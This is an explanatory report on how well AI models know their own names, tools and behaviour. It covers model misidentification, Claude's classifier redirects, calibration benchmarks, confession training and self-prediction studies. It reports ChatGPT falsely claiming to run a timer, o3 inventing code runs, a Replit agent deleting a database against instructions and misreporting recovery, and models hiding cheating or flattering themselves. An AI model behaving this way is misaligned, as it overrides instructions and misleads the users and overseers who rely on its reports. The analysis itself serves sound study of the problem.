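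Post-training seems to teach models their family name better than their version. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used the makers' APIs to test four reasoning models, which work through a question in writing before they answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact name. A likely reason is that family names stay the same for years while version numbers change. Claude's system prompt states the version in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who use the API have to supply it themselves.

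If a company only weakly trains a model to know its own name, the model may give a name that other assistants use in its training text. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey on the forum LessWrong, reports that DeepSeek V3 called itself ChatGPT and that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it was ChatGPT in reply to one prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another.

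Some of this text comes from the web, and some may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* describes a model that reproduces identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which developers use in code to select a Claude model. The model probably learned these identifiers from text connected with Claude.

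A wrong name can also be deliberate. In an example from OpenAI, the developer of a bot called Fred hides which model it runs on. When a product combines several models, the assistant may give the name of a model other than the one answering.

### How often models give the wrong name

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure the problem in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. They asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions, stopping at the first answer that misstated the model's identity, maker or abilities. Seven models (26%) gave such an answer, and most of the errors were about who had created the model. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, made no mistakes, though it had earlier seemed to say that OpenAI developed it.

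Many people had suspected that such models were relabelled copies of ChatGPT. Li and colleagues compared the mix of word types in the models' answers, found clear differences between the confused models and the ones they claimed to be, and attributed the confusion to hallucination. The differences are good evidence against relabelling, but they don't rule out distillation, because a model can learn ChatGPT's name from transcripts without fully copying its style.

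They also surveyed 208 users, who said which tasks they would still use a model for after various errors. An arithmetic mistake reduced the total number of tasks chosen by 14%, while identity errors reduced it by 34% to 41%, depending on the kind. The situations were hypothetical, but the respondents took a wrong name as a sign of more serious problems.

Later surveys found higher shares. In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, 36 of 102 models named a different model at least once. *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, from 2026, asked 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" without a system prompt. About 60% of them at least once gave a name that didn't match their official one, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers.

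The two figures are compatible because a model is more likely to give a wrong name at least once if it is asked more times. If it gives a wrong name with probability p each time, the chance of at least one wrong name in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, that chance is 10% for 10 attempts and 54% for 77. So the rise from 26% to 60% doesn't show that models have become worse. For someone who asks once, the rate per answer matters more, and for most models it is low.

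The rate of false identity claims can be much higher under indirect questioning. For *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) wrote 12 prompts, including one about a museum exhibit on the model 50 years from now and another about a film detective tracing its origins. A second model asked up to three follow-up questions, each more direct than the last. The table shows the share of conversations in which the tested model directly claimed a false identity.

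| Model | False identity claimed | Newer version | False identity claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74% | Qwen3.6-Plus | 14% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61% | Kimi K2.6 | 11% |

The share ranged from 0% to 82% across all 16 models, with MiniMax-M2.5 the highest. GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B were at or near zero. Models that gave a false identity mostly named OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as their developer.

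These rates depend partly on the scoring. One false claim counted even if the model also gave its real name, and an AI judge made all the final decisions. Krishna and Jain checked some of these decisions and found that the judge was inconsistent in separating direct claims from hedged ones. The scoring is a less likely explanation for the sharp drop between versions, since the same test was used for both. The drop suggests that companies can largely fix the problem in training.

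### ChatGPT Voice and GPT-6

On 13 September 2026, a content creator called Husk posted a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode miscounted the letter "e" in "seventeen". *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the assistant described its underlying model, GPT-6, as "pretty much" the smartest there is. It then insisted that the word has three e's, even after spelling it out with four. An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that ChatGPT Voice still ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1. The employee explained that this model can delegate to more powerful ones but had not done so in the video.

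OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes GPT-Live-1 as a model that listens and speaks at the same time. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, the model passes the work to a background model and brings the result into the conversation. The background model was GPT-5.5 at the launch on 8 July, and OpenAI promised to update it as new models came out.

"Which model are you?" therefore has two reasonable answers in voice mode. By mid-September, the background model that handles harder questions may well have been a version of GPT-6, so "GPT-6" would be correct for that part of the product. But it was wrong for the answers in the video, and anyone who believed it would have blamed GPT-6 for GPT-Live-1's mistake.

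Nobody has publicly explained why the assistant gave that name. GPT-Live-1 came out almost two months before GPT-6, so its original training is unlikely to have identified it as GPT-6. OpenAI may have named the background model in the voice model's instructions, and the voice model may have given that name as its own. The name could also have come from something Husk said earlier in the conversation, or from years of speculation about a future GPT-6.

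### Claude's redirect from Fable to Opus

Anthropic checks requests to its Fable models with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* also lists a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI models. The classifiers also read files, search results and Claude's memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch to another model.

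When a classifier flags a request, an Opus model usually answers it instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the choice of Opus model depends on the subject of the request. Requests to the newer Opus models can also be passed to another model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user selected | Flagged cybersecurity request goes to | Flagged biology request goes to |
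|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, at launch in June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No redirect |

In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Fable 5 initially passed most biology and chemistry requests to another model, so a biologist could have been redirected every day while a novelist never was. The figure also comes from early data, and Anthropic has since changed the biology classifier to catch fewer harmless requests.

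Anthropic gives Opus 5 a passage from a June blog post to use when explaining the switch to users. The passage names Opus 5 as the model that answers redirected queries, but the original post names Claude Opus 4.8. The two texts otherwise match word for word, so Anthropic changed the name inside the quotation marks. If Opus 5 quotes the passage, it will attribute to the post a sentence that the post doesn't contain.

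The new name makes the passage more accurate for biology but less accurate for cybersecurity, the only risk it mentions, because cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. The passage also calls Opus 5 the "next-most-capable model", which has not been a good description since Opus 5.5 came out in September. The prompt mentions only Fable users, although Opus 5 also receives flagged biology requests from people who selected Opus 5.5. Anthropic could fix these problems by describing the current routing in its own words, outside the quotation.

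### Switching models during a conversation

Users can also switch models themselves in the middle of a chat. The new model receives the earlier messages as text, including any in which the previous model gave its name. Suppose Fable 5.2 has introduced itself and the user switches to Opus 5. If Opus 5 treats every earlier reply as its own, it might call itself "Fable 5.2" or apologize for the earlier introduction as if it had been a mistake.

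In one sentence of the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic explains that people can switch models, so earlier messages that give a different name or knowledge cutoff "may still be accurate". This should keep Opus 5 from wrongly correcting those messages, but it doesn't identify which model wrote a message that contains no name.

After an automatic redirect, the model menu stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, so Opus will also answer later questions that no classifier would have flagged.

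### Checking the model without asking it

When Claude's apps redirect a flagged request to another model, the label on the reply is better evidence of which model wrote it than the model's own account. The apps also show a notice of the switch. Users can turn off automatic switching in the settings, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

Even with a label, users may not be able to tell which model is answering. In January 2026, a programmer selected Claude Opus 4.5 in Google's coding tool Antigravity, but the model called itself Claude Sonnet 4. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* (2026), the programmer asks whether the tool had switched models or the model had given the wrong name. The label and the model's answer aren't enough to determine which happened.

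A correct label also doesn't guarantee that users get the model's full ability. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage in Anthropic's technical report on Fable 5. Anthropic had limited the model's effectiveness on some AI-development requests and did not plan to notify users. After protests, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make these safeguards visible.

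Developers have a more precise record. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that each API response has a "model" field naming the model that answered. If the developer has turned on Anthropic's automatic fallback, the usage record in the response also lists each model that handled the request. Developers need to check that record because some redirected replies carry no marker in their content, and a program that logs only the model it requested will record the wrong one when a reply is redirected.

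Documentation can describe which models a product is meant to use, but it can't show which one wrote a particular reply. On its launch page for GPT-Live, OpenAI names the background model for July and says it will change.

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) describes a check that, unlike those above, doesn't rely on the provider's word. It compares a model's one-word answers to everyday requests, such as "Name a smell", with profiles of how often 94 known models give each answer. A model that answers "petrichor" when most answer "lavender" will tend to give that answer again. With forty answers, the method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. A model can't identify itself this way in a chat, because it doesn't have the profiles of its own and other models' answers.

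Parikh used the method to check 96 services offering open models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. The answers matched the advertised model in 92 cases. One of the other four services sold Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, but its answers resembled those of Google's Gemma 4. For three test messages, it billed exactly the number of input tokens that Gemma 4 would count. It also identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three attempts. The provider insisted it was serving Llama. The self-report correctly contradicted the label in this case, but it would have been weak evidence on its own.

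Another service, sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash, identified itself as DeepSeek, but its word choices suggested a different model, and Parikh could not determine which one. A third service matched an older Kimi model, probably because the provider had turned reasoning off.

The method can only assign a model outside the 94 to its nearest relative, and in tests a system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. It also works better on a service that always uses the same model than on a product that may send each message to a different one. Asking Claude to name a smell won't trigger a biology classifier, so the test could correctly identify Fable in a chat where Opus had answered the question the user cared about.

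## What the assistant can do now and what it has just done

The same model may have different tools in different chats. ChatGPT, for example, may be able to search the web in one chat but not in another. Even if the tool is available, the user needs to know whether the assistant used it and whether it worked.

In the spring of 2026, the journalist Amanda Caswell told ChatGPT's voice mode that she was baking cookies and asked for a 10-minute timer. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence*, the assistant replied, "I've started a 10-minute timer for you," and said it would tell her when the time was up. Half an hour later, she had heard nothing. When she questioned it, ChatGPT said it had timed the 10 minutes perfectly.

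In that short reply, the assistant claimed "I can do this", "I did this" and "I will succeed at this". Any of these claims can be false even if the other two are true. For example, an assistant may have a working timer but fail to start it, or it may start the timer but the timer may not ring.

### How a model learns which tools it has

A model learns which tools it has from the descriptions in its input, which typically include each tool's name, when to use it and the details the model must supply. For an invented tool called start_timer, the description might be "Sounds an alert after a given number of seconds." To set a 10-minute timer, the model writes a request containing the tool's name and the number 600, and other software runs the clock.

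Without a description of a timer tool, the model can't send a request that the software will act on. It can still write "I've started your timer", because writing a sentence requires no tool. Its training text has many examples of phone assistants setting timers when asked, and the user's request also suggests that the assistant can set one.

A company can also remove a tool that a model learned about in training. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI removed canvas, a panel for editing text and code, from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking, but kept it in some older models for a limited time. A model trained on many conversations that used canvas might still offer it.

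An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and deny having a tool that it has. The denial can come from a stock phrase learned in post-training, such as "I don't have access". It can also come from an earlier denial in the same chat, which stays in the assistant's input and which later answers tend to agree with. New features add to the problem by making earlier descriptions outdated. For example, ChatGPT's voice model GPT-Live gained file uploads on 7 August 2026 and plugins on 23 September, so anything written about it at its July launch describes an assistant without either.

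A voice assistant may also depend on another model's tools. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* explains that GPT-Live-1 can delegate actions to the models and tools it is paired with. If the voice model's input doesn't describe what those models and tools can do, the voice model may say the product can't do something that it can.

The name "ChatGPT Voice" covers several sets of abilities too. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* lists three options: Live, Advanced and Standard. Live can use plugins but can't see the user's screen. Advanced can see it on a phone, for eligible subscribers. OpenAI will retire Advanced and Standard on 11 December 2026, but Advanced will continue to power video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can do so. The answer to "Can you see my screen?" will therefore still depend on which part of the product the person is using.

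### The ChatGPT timer

Caswell got the idea for her test from Husk, the content creator who later caught ChatGPT Voice naming the wrong model. In a viral video, Husk asked the voice mode to time him running a mile. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* reports that ChatGPT made up a time and insisted it had kept track.

In April 2026 Laurie Segall, host of the show Mostly Human, played the video to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He called it "a known issue" and said the voice model could not start a timer or keep track of time. Altman estimated it would take "maybe another year before something like that works well".

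Husk then got ChatGPT to confirm that it had a timer, which it described as "just a basic part of what I can do", and played it the clip of Altman. ChatGPT replied that some voice models might not be able to time things, but that it could. Husk asked it to time another mile and said almost immediately that he had finished. It gave him a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds.

That is a believable time for an amateur runner, so it probably came from what the model had learned about running, and it can't have come from a clock. The response to Altman is more revealing because the model's input included a correct statement about its limits from the head of the company that made it. The output reconciled that statement with the earlier claim by describing the model as an exception.

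Husk makes comedy out of ChatGPT's failures and presumably doesn't post the attempts that go well, so his videos show that the mistake can happen but not how often. Caswell's test used an ordinary request, which makes it less likely that Husk had found an unusual way to provoke the mistake.

*Timer Simulation and Expectation alignment*, a post on OpenAI's forum that a user wrote with ChatGPT, argues that the wording is a bigger problem than the missing feature. In the session it describes, ChatGPT could note a future time and check it later, but only if the user remembered to ask. A text model runs only when it receives input, so an alert needs other software that keeps running.

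### Whether timers work now

OpenAI has since added several features that involve time.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | What it offers someone who wants a timer |
|---|---|---|
| June | ChatGPT began to roll out a more capable system for scheduling tasks | One-time and recurring reminders |
| 8 July | GPT-Live became the main voice model | A "better sense of time" in conversation, with no mention of timers |
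| 21 August | ChatGPT began to take better account of the user's local time | Knowledge of the time of day, which doesn't by itself measure a run |
| 25 August | Free users could have three active scheduled tasks | Reminders within "flexible scheduling windows" |
| 23 September | Live began to support plugins | A timer only if some plugin provides one |

*ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day* (Sood, 2026) lists the June limits as three active tasks on the Go plan and 15 on Pro and Enterprise. A scheduled task can remind someone to call the dentist, but a flexible window is too imprecise for a reminder to take cookies out of the oven.

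None of these changes adds a stopwatch or countdown to ChatGPT Voice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for late June to the end of October don't announce one, and neither do OpenAI's entries for November. The voice help page lists web search, memory, plugins and other abilities, but no timer. ChatGPT can now set reminders, but OpenAI has not announced that its voice mode can time a run, and Altman's year ends in April 2027.

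The lack of an announcement doesn't prove that the feature is missing, because companies sometimes add small features without listing them. GPT-Live is also a different model from the one Husk tested in April. It processes sound continuously and decides many times a second whether to speak, wait or use a tool, so it is better placed to track elapsed time. Asking it for a one-minute timer and watching a clock would show whether it can.

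Text chat may offer another way around the problem. Since October, ChatGPT has been able to build small interactive tools inside a conversation, such as calculators and games. If it built a countdown timer this way, an ordinary program would do the counting, so the model wouldn't have to track time itself.

### OpenAI's advice to try the action

OpenAI's help page *How to Ask ChatGPT About Its Features* explains that ChatGPT may respond as if it were checking its own systems, for example by mentioning "an issue with tool access", when it can't see them. It can't observe network connections, run diagnostics, or predict whether a tool will work before trying it. The model infers such statements from the conversation so far, so "I'm seeing an error" is therefore not a reason to wait for OpenAI to fix something.

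OpenAI also says ChatGPT can tell users which features are active, yet advises them to try an action instead of asking whether ChatGPT "has access". The claim and the advice are consistent if the model can read its tool descriptions but doesn't always answer from them.

Trying a feature is better than asking the chatbot about it because trying can produce evidence outside the conversation. OpenAI also promises that if someone asks ChatGPT to save a note to memory, it will confirm the action if memory is available and tell them if it isn't. Caswell's test is a counterexample, because she asked for the action directly, as OpenAI recommends, and got a confirmation of something that had not happened.

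The test therefore has to include a check of the result. It is better to look for a saved note in the memory settings than to ask about it in the same chat, which proves nothing because the note is still in the conversation. The user can check a file by opening it and an email by looking in the sent folder.

OpenAI gives similar advice about ChatGPT Wallet, a newer feature described in its November release notes. Wallet lets an agent buy things with a saved card after the user authorizes the purchase. OpenAI warns that approval alone doesn't confirm an order and tells users to check the merchant's confirmation. In Live, some plugin actions also need on-screen approval, and saying "yes" aloud doesn't count, so an assistant that said "I've sent it" after only a spoken yes would be wrong.

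Asking an assistant to do something is also a poor way to test whether it can when the action is hard to undo. For example, a user who tests whether it can delete folders by asking it to delete an important one could lose that folder.

### "You now have access to memory"

On the help page, OpenAI also recommends typing "Forget all previous context" and "You now have access to memory" if ChatGPT keeps treating a feature as unavailable "when it should be" available. OpenAI says this helps ChatGPT re-evaluate the chat's configuration accurately.

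Neither sentence changes the configuration. The software connects tools based on the account, plan and settings, which a user's message doesn't alter. "Forget all previous context" doesn't delete anything either, since the earlier messages, including the mistaken denial, normally remain in the input. The new sentences only prompt the model to answer differently.

If memory is connected, that may be enough to make the model stop repeating its denial and try the tool, which then works. If memory isn't connected, the same sentence makes the model more likely to claim it has a tool that it lacks.

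Suppose memory is on in 80 of 100 chats. The model wrongly denies having it in 8 of those, and correctly denies having it in the 20 chats where it is off. If every user who gets a denial types the tip and the model always goes along with it, the tip corrects 8 answers and makes 20 correct ones false. Before the tip, 20 of the 28 denials were right. Afterwards, the model claims to have memory in every chat, so users can't learn from its answer whether memory is on.

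OpenAI limits the tip to features that should be available, which improves these odds if the user has checked the settings first. Even then, the wording has no advantage over starting a new chat, which OpenAI also recommends and which removes the old denial without telling the model what to say.

The timer case also casts doubt on how reliably such a sentence works. Husk gave ChatGPT a true statement that it lacked an ability, but ChatGPT kept claiming to have it. A user's statement about the model's tools doesn't change those tools, and it may or may not change the model's answer.

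### Actions that never happened

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce studied false claims by a model about actions it had taken, in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The researchers tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 without giving it a tool for running code. They used conversations written by people and others generated by an AI system that looked for false claims, then searched the transcripts for more examples.

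The o3 model often claimed to have run code. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number, and o3 said it had generated and tested one with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying error. In another conversation, it claimed to have run a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

A likely explanation is that OpenAI had trained o3 on tasks where it did have a code tool, so descriptions of running code had often accompanied good answers. Transluce also pointed out that o3 could not see its private reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how it had found the number, it had to construct an account from the visible answer. The test was designed to find failures in an unreleased model, so it doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use.

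In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway. It admitted the deletion but wrongly said that it had destroyed all the versions and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible in this case. Lemkin tried the rollback himself, and it worked.

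In the same conversation, the agent truthfully admitted the deletion and falsely claimed that the data couldn't be recovered. Its frankness about the deletion may have made the false claim more believable. That claim could have led Lemkin to give up data that he could restore in minutes, even though saying something can't be done often seems cautious.

Two months later, OpenAI added principles to its Model Spec that an agent should minimize irreversible actions, disclose them, and prefer reversible ones. An agent can't reliably follow these principles if it is wrong about which actions are reversible, as Replit's agent was. The rollback software could supply this information, for example by returning a list of available backups when the agent requests one.

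### Predicting success

A model's statement that it will succeed at a task is a forecast, and researchers usually judge forecasts by their calibration. A model is well calibrated if it succeeds at about 80% of the tasks to which it assigns an 80% chance of success, and overconfident if it succeeds less often than it predicts.

*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University news story by Bittel, describes a 2025 study in *Memory & Cognition* that compared people with four chatbots. Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues had both groups answer trivia questions, predict the results of American football games and the Academy Awards, and identify hand-drawn sketches. Participants estimated their scores before and after each task.

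People and chatbots were both overconfident beforehand, but only the people adjusted their estimates afterwards. Cash gives the example of someone who expects 18 correct answers, gets 15, and then guesses they got 16. The chatbots' most extreme result came from the sketches.

| Gemini on 20 sketches | Average number |
|---|---|
| Predicted before the task | 10.03 |
| Identified correctly | 0.93 |
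| Estimated after the task | 14.40 |

Gemini overestimated its score by about 9 sketches before the task and by more than 13 afterwards, so its estimate rose even though it had failed almost completely. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches on average, about as many as the human participants.

The researchers collected their data over two years and switched to new versions of the models as they came out, so the overconfidence wasn't limited to one release. All of the models are now old, though, and Oppenheimer notes that they would have been well calibrated on a question with an answer on the web, such as the population of London. Newer models can also be underconfident, as GPT-6 Astra was when it denied knowing financial facts that it often got right.

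Cash suggests asking a chatbot how confident it is, and treating low confidence as a good reason to distrust the answer but high confidence as only weak support for it.

Longer tasks are harder to forecast because small risks add up. If a task has 20 steps and the model has a 98% chance of completing each one, independently of the others, its chance of completing all of them is 0.98^20, or about 67%. A model that correctly estimates its chance of completing each step could still be far too confident about completing the whole task.

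*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models can predict their own success on tasks. All the models were overconfident, although most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete and which they would fail. Some, but not all, became more realistic after the researchers showed them their earlier failures. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. That is a reason to check an agent's work partway through, since its reports of good progress may be least reliable near the end.

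### What a calibration score measures

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 14,381 items covering 15 abilities, several of which are relevant to self-reports. One part asks a model to answer hard questions and state its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. The researchers sort the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and calculate the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. The average of these differences, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error (ECE), and the score is 1 − ECE.

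Suppose a model attempts 100 questions. It is 90% confident about 60 of them and gets 42 right, which is 70%. It is 60% confident about the other 40 and gets 20 right, which is 50%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16, so the model scores 84 out of 100 for calibration.

A second model gets the same 62 questions right but states a confidence of 62% every time. Its ECE is zero and its score is 100, although its forecasts don't help anyone decide which answers to check. The first model is overconfident, but its answers are more likely to be right when it states higher confidence. Researchers call this "discrimination", and it matters more to a user who has time to check only some of the answers.

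The test of how accurately models report the limits of their knowledge has a similar weakness. After a model has answered a question, Li and colleagues ask whether it thinks it knows how to solve the question. The model scores a point for saying yes after a correct answer or no after an incorrect one. A model that gets only 20% of a set of hard questions right could therefore score 80 out of 100 by saying no every time.

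Another part comes close to testing whether a model can report what it has just done. The model solves a problem that contains both necessary and irrelevant conditions, then lists the ones it used. Its F1 score is twice the number of correctly listed conditions, divided by the sum of the number listed and the number that were necessary. If four conditions were necessary and the model lists those four and one irrelevant one, it scores 8/9, or 0.89. But the score compares the model's list with what a correct solution needs, and the model may have reached the right answer in some other way. A high score therefore shows that the model can give a sensible account of a solution, but not necessarily an accurate account of its own.

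AwarenessBench also includes questions about what a model could do. One is whether the model would persuade someone better by responding thoughtfully to messages or by relying on its charm, wit and beauty. On this part, the models' average score was only 62% above random guessing, one of the smallest gains in the benchmark. These questions are much easier than the question of whether a particular chat has a timer, because their answers are the same for every language model and don't depend on its tools.

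Overall scores, which also cover social understanding and planning, ranged from 45.8 to 66.1, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring highest. On a smaller set of 153 questions, the best model scored 66.8 and 12 engineers averaged 66.7. Most models scored clearly lower than people on the parts about their own thinking and knowledge. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products.

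### Training models to confess

OpenAI has also tried to train models to report what they did. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. After the model gives its normal answer, it is asked to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

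The training rewards the answer and the confession separately. Ordinary training may reward a model for an answer that looks good, even if the model cheated to produce it. In this method, another model grades the confession only for honesty, and the grade does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a programming test therefore loses no reward by admitting it, and gains some if the grader finds the admission accurate.

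The researchers tried this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tests designed to provoke misbehaviour such as cheating and ignoring instructions. The model often admitted to faults that its main answer had concealed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. On average, it both broke the rules and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

That percentage counts all the cases, including those in which the model behaved well. A model that misbehaved in 10% of cases and concealed it in 44% of those would also score 4.4%. Someone deciding whether to rely on a clean confession needs to know both how often the model misbehaves and how often it admits doing so.

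Confessions let a company or developer detect the misbehaviour if somebody reads them or a program acts on them, but they don't prevent it. A person using a voice assistant to time a run would need the admission in the answer itself.

Training for honesty works best when the model has the relevant information. In the timer case, the input contained no result from a timer tool, so a model trained to check for one could have reported that it hadn't started a timer. But even an honest model will repeat a tool's false report of success. The developer can prevent this by having the software check the result first, for instance by reading a saved file back before it confirms to the model that the file exists.

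## Whether a model can predict its own behaviour and observe its own workings

Timers, price lists and routing rules lie outside the model, but some questions are about the model itself. A user may ask whether an assistant would stick to a correct answer if contradicted, or why it recommended one laptop over another. If models have any special knowledge of themselves, it should show in their answers to questions like these.

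Such answers could draw on two abilities. Self-prediction means forecasting how the model would behave in a described situation. Introspection means reporting on the model's internal state in a way that depends causally on that state, and not only on general knowledge. A model might have one ability without the other, just as a person can notice a headache without being able to predict how often they will lose their temper next month.

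### Telling self-knowledge from general knowledge

An assistant that says it would refuse to help build a bomb is probably right, but anyone who has used a few chatbots could make the same prediction. An assistant's predictions about itself are evidence of self-knowledge only if they are more accurate than predictions based on how AI assistants generally behave.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this comparison using nine behavioural tests. Among other things, the tests measure bias in loan and job decisions, lying under pressure, choosing wrong answers for extra points, and whether an airline's booking agent breaks company policy when a customer keeps insisting. They tested nine models but list twelve, because Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each appear twice, once with reasoning off and once with it set to low.

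Each evaluation has several conditions, such as exam subjects or types of customer request. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each condition, then tried to predict those rates with fifteen methods. Some methods asked the model about itself, and others asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". Another averaged the rates measured for the other models.

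Blandfort and Pawar scored each method by the correlation r between predicted and measured rates. r is +1 if the two rise and fall together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Suppose a model gives in to a user's objections on 10% of history questions, 20% of law questions and 60% of physics questions. Predictions of 1%, 2% and 6% would have an r of +1, although they are far too low. So r measures how well a model predicts where it is most likely to give in, and they measured overstatement and understatement separately. If a model predicts the same rate for every condition, r is undefined, and they counted it as zero.

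Even a perfect predictor would score below +1, because the measured rates are partly due to chance. If a model gives in 30% of the time and researchers test it on 20 questions, the measured rate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation that someone who knew the true rates would get. They simulated pairs of repeated measurements, correlated them with each other and took the square root. For example, if the simulated measurements correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and an r of 0.24 is 30% of that ceiling. They left out cases with a ceiling below about 0.71.

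### Llama 3.3 and the insistent user

One of the nine evaluations tests sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It uses questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The model answers a question, the user insists that a different option is right, and the researchers record how often the model abandons a correct answer.

When asked in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B estimated 0 for every subject. But it did give in, and more often in some subjects than in others, so its estimates were too low and did not reflect the differences between subjects.

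The researchers then showed Llama the exact questions and the user's objections and asked it to predict its response to each, which raised r to +0.20. The average rate of the other models reached +0.37, so someone who had never used Llama could have predicted better than Llama itself where it would give in.

### What the models knew about themselves

The results across all nine evaluations follow the same pattern.

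| What the prediction was based on | Whose behaviour the question was about | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured record in other conditions | The model itself | +0.19 |
| The same record, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | The model under test | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | +0.24 |
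| The exact test items | AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each asked about itself | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | No question asked | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself rather than about AI agents in general didn't. When the model was shown the exact items, both questions led to about equally accurate predictions, and the small difference could be due to chance. A model's own record was also no more useful to that model than to an outside reader.

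The +0.35 for other models' answers is a slightly unfair comparison, because averaging several answers reduces noise. A fairer check compares each model's answers with the behaviour of every model in turn. The answers matched the model's own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25, so there was almost no sign of knowledge specific to the model answering.

On some tests, models behave so similarly that there is little self-knowledge to have, but on others they differ greatly. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in exam accuracy is specific to one model, compared with about 97% in the evaluation where the share is highest, one of those that test whether an agent follows policy. On the airline policy test, where models differ greatly, self-report still scored only +0.01, and seeing the opening of the conversation raised this to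 +0.11. That result is weak evidence on its own, because the test had only seven conditions and a model can't easily foresee how a long conversation will develop.

### A bias in the model's favour

Self-reports were also too flattering. On average, they were 19 percentage points below the measured rates. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they could see the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted a higher rate for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned analyses.

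One possible reason, suggested by the wording of the answers, is that a model asked "would you" tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", while a model asked about AI agents in general tends to estimate a frequency. In a separate check on the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly 0, compared with 49% of the answers about AI agents in general. Describing the test more explicitly made this worse. One Gemini model predicted that it would choose the wrong answer for points 75% of the time, but it predicted 0% once the description made clear that the test measured this.

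A user who asks an assistant whether it would ever make up a source will therefore probably be told how assistants are supposed to behave. The assistant may well behave that way, but its answer is poor evidence that it does.

### Larger models and extra training

The three most capable models were not clearly better than the smaller models at predicting their own behaviour. Their self-reports scored 0.02 higher (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17), which does not rule out a modest advantage. When they predicted better, they also predicted other models' behaviour better, which suggests that they understand AI assistants in general better.

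Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models, meaning they trained the finished models further on a narrow set of examples. These recorded how often the model itself had answered yes to various kinds of question. All four became better at predicting this tendency, but the gains didn't carry over broadly to the nine evaluations.

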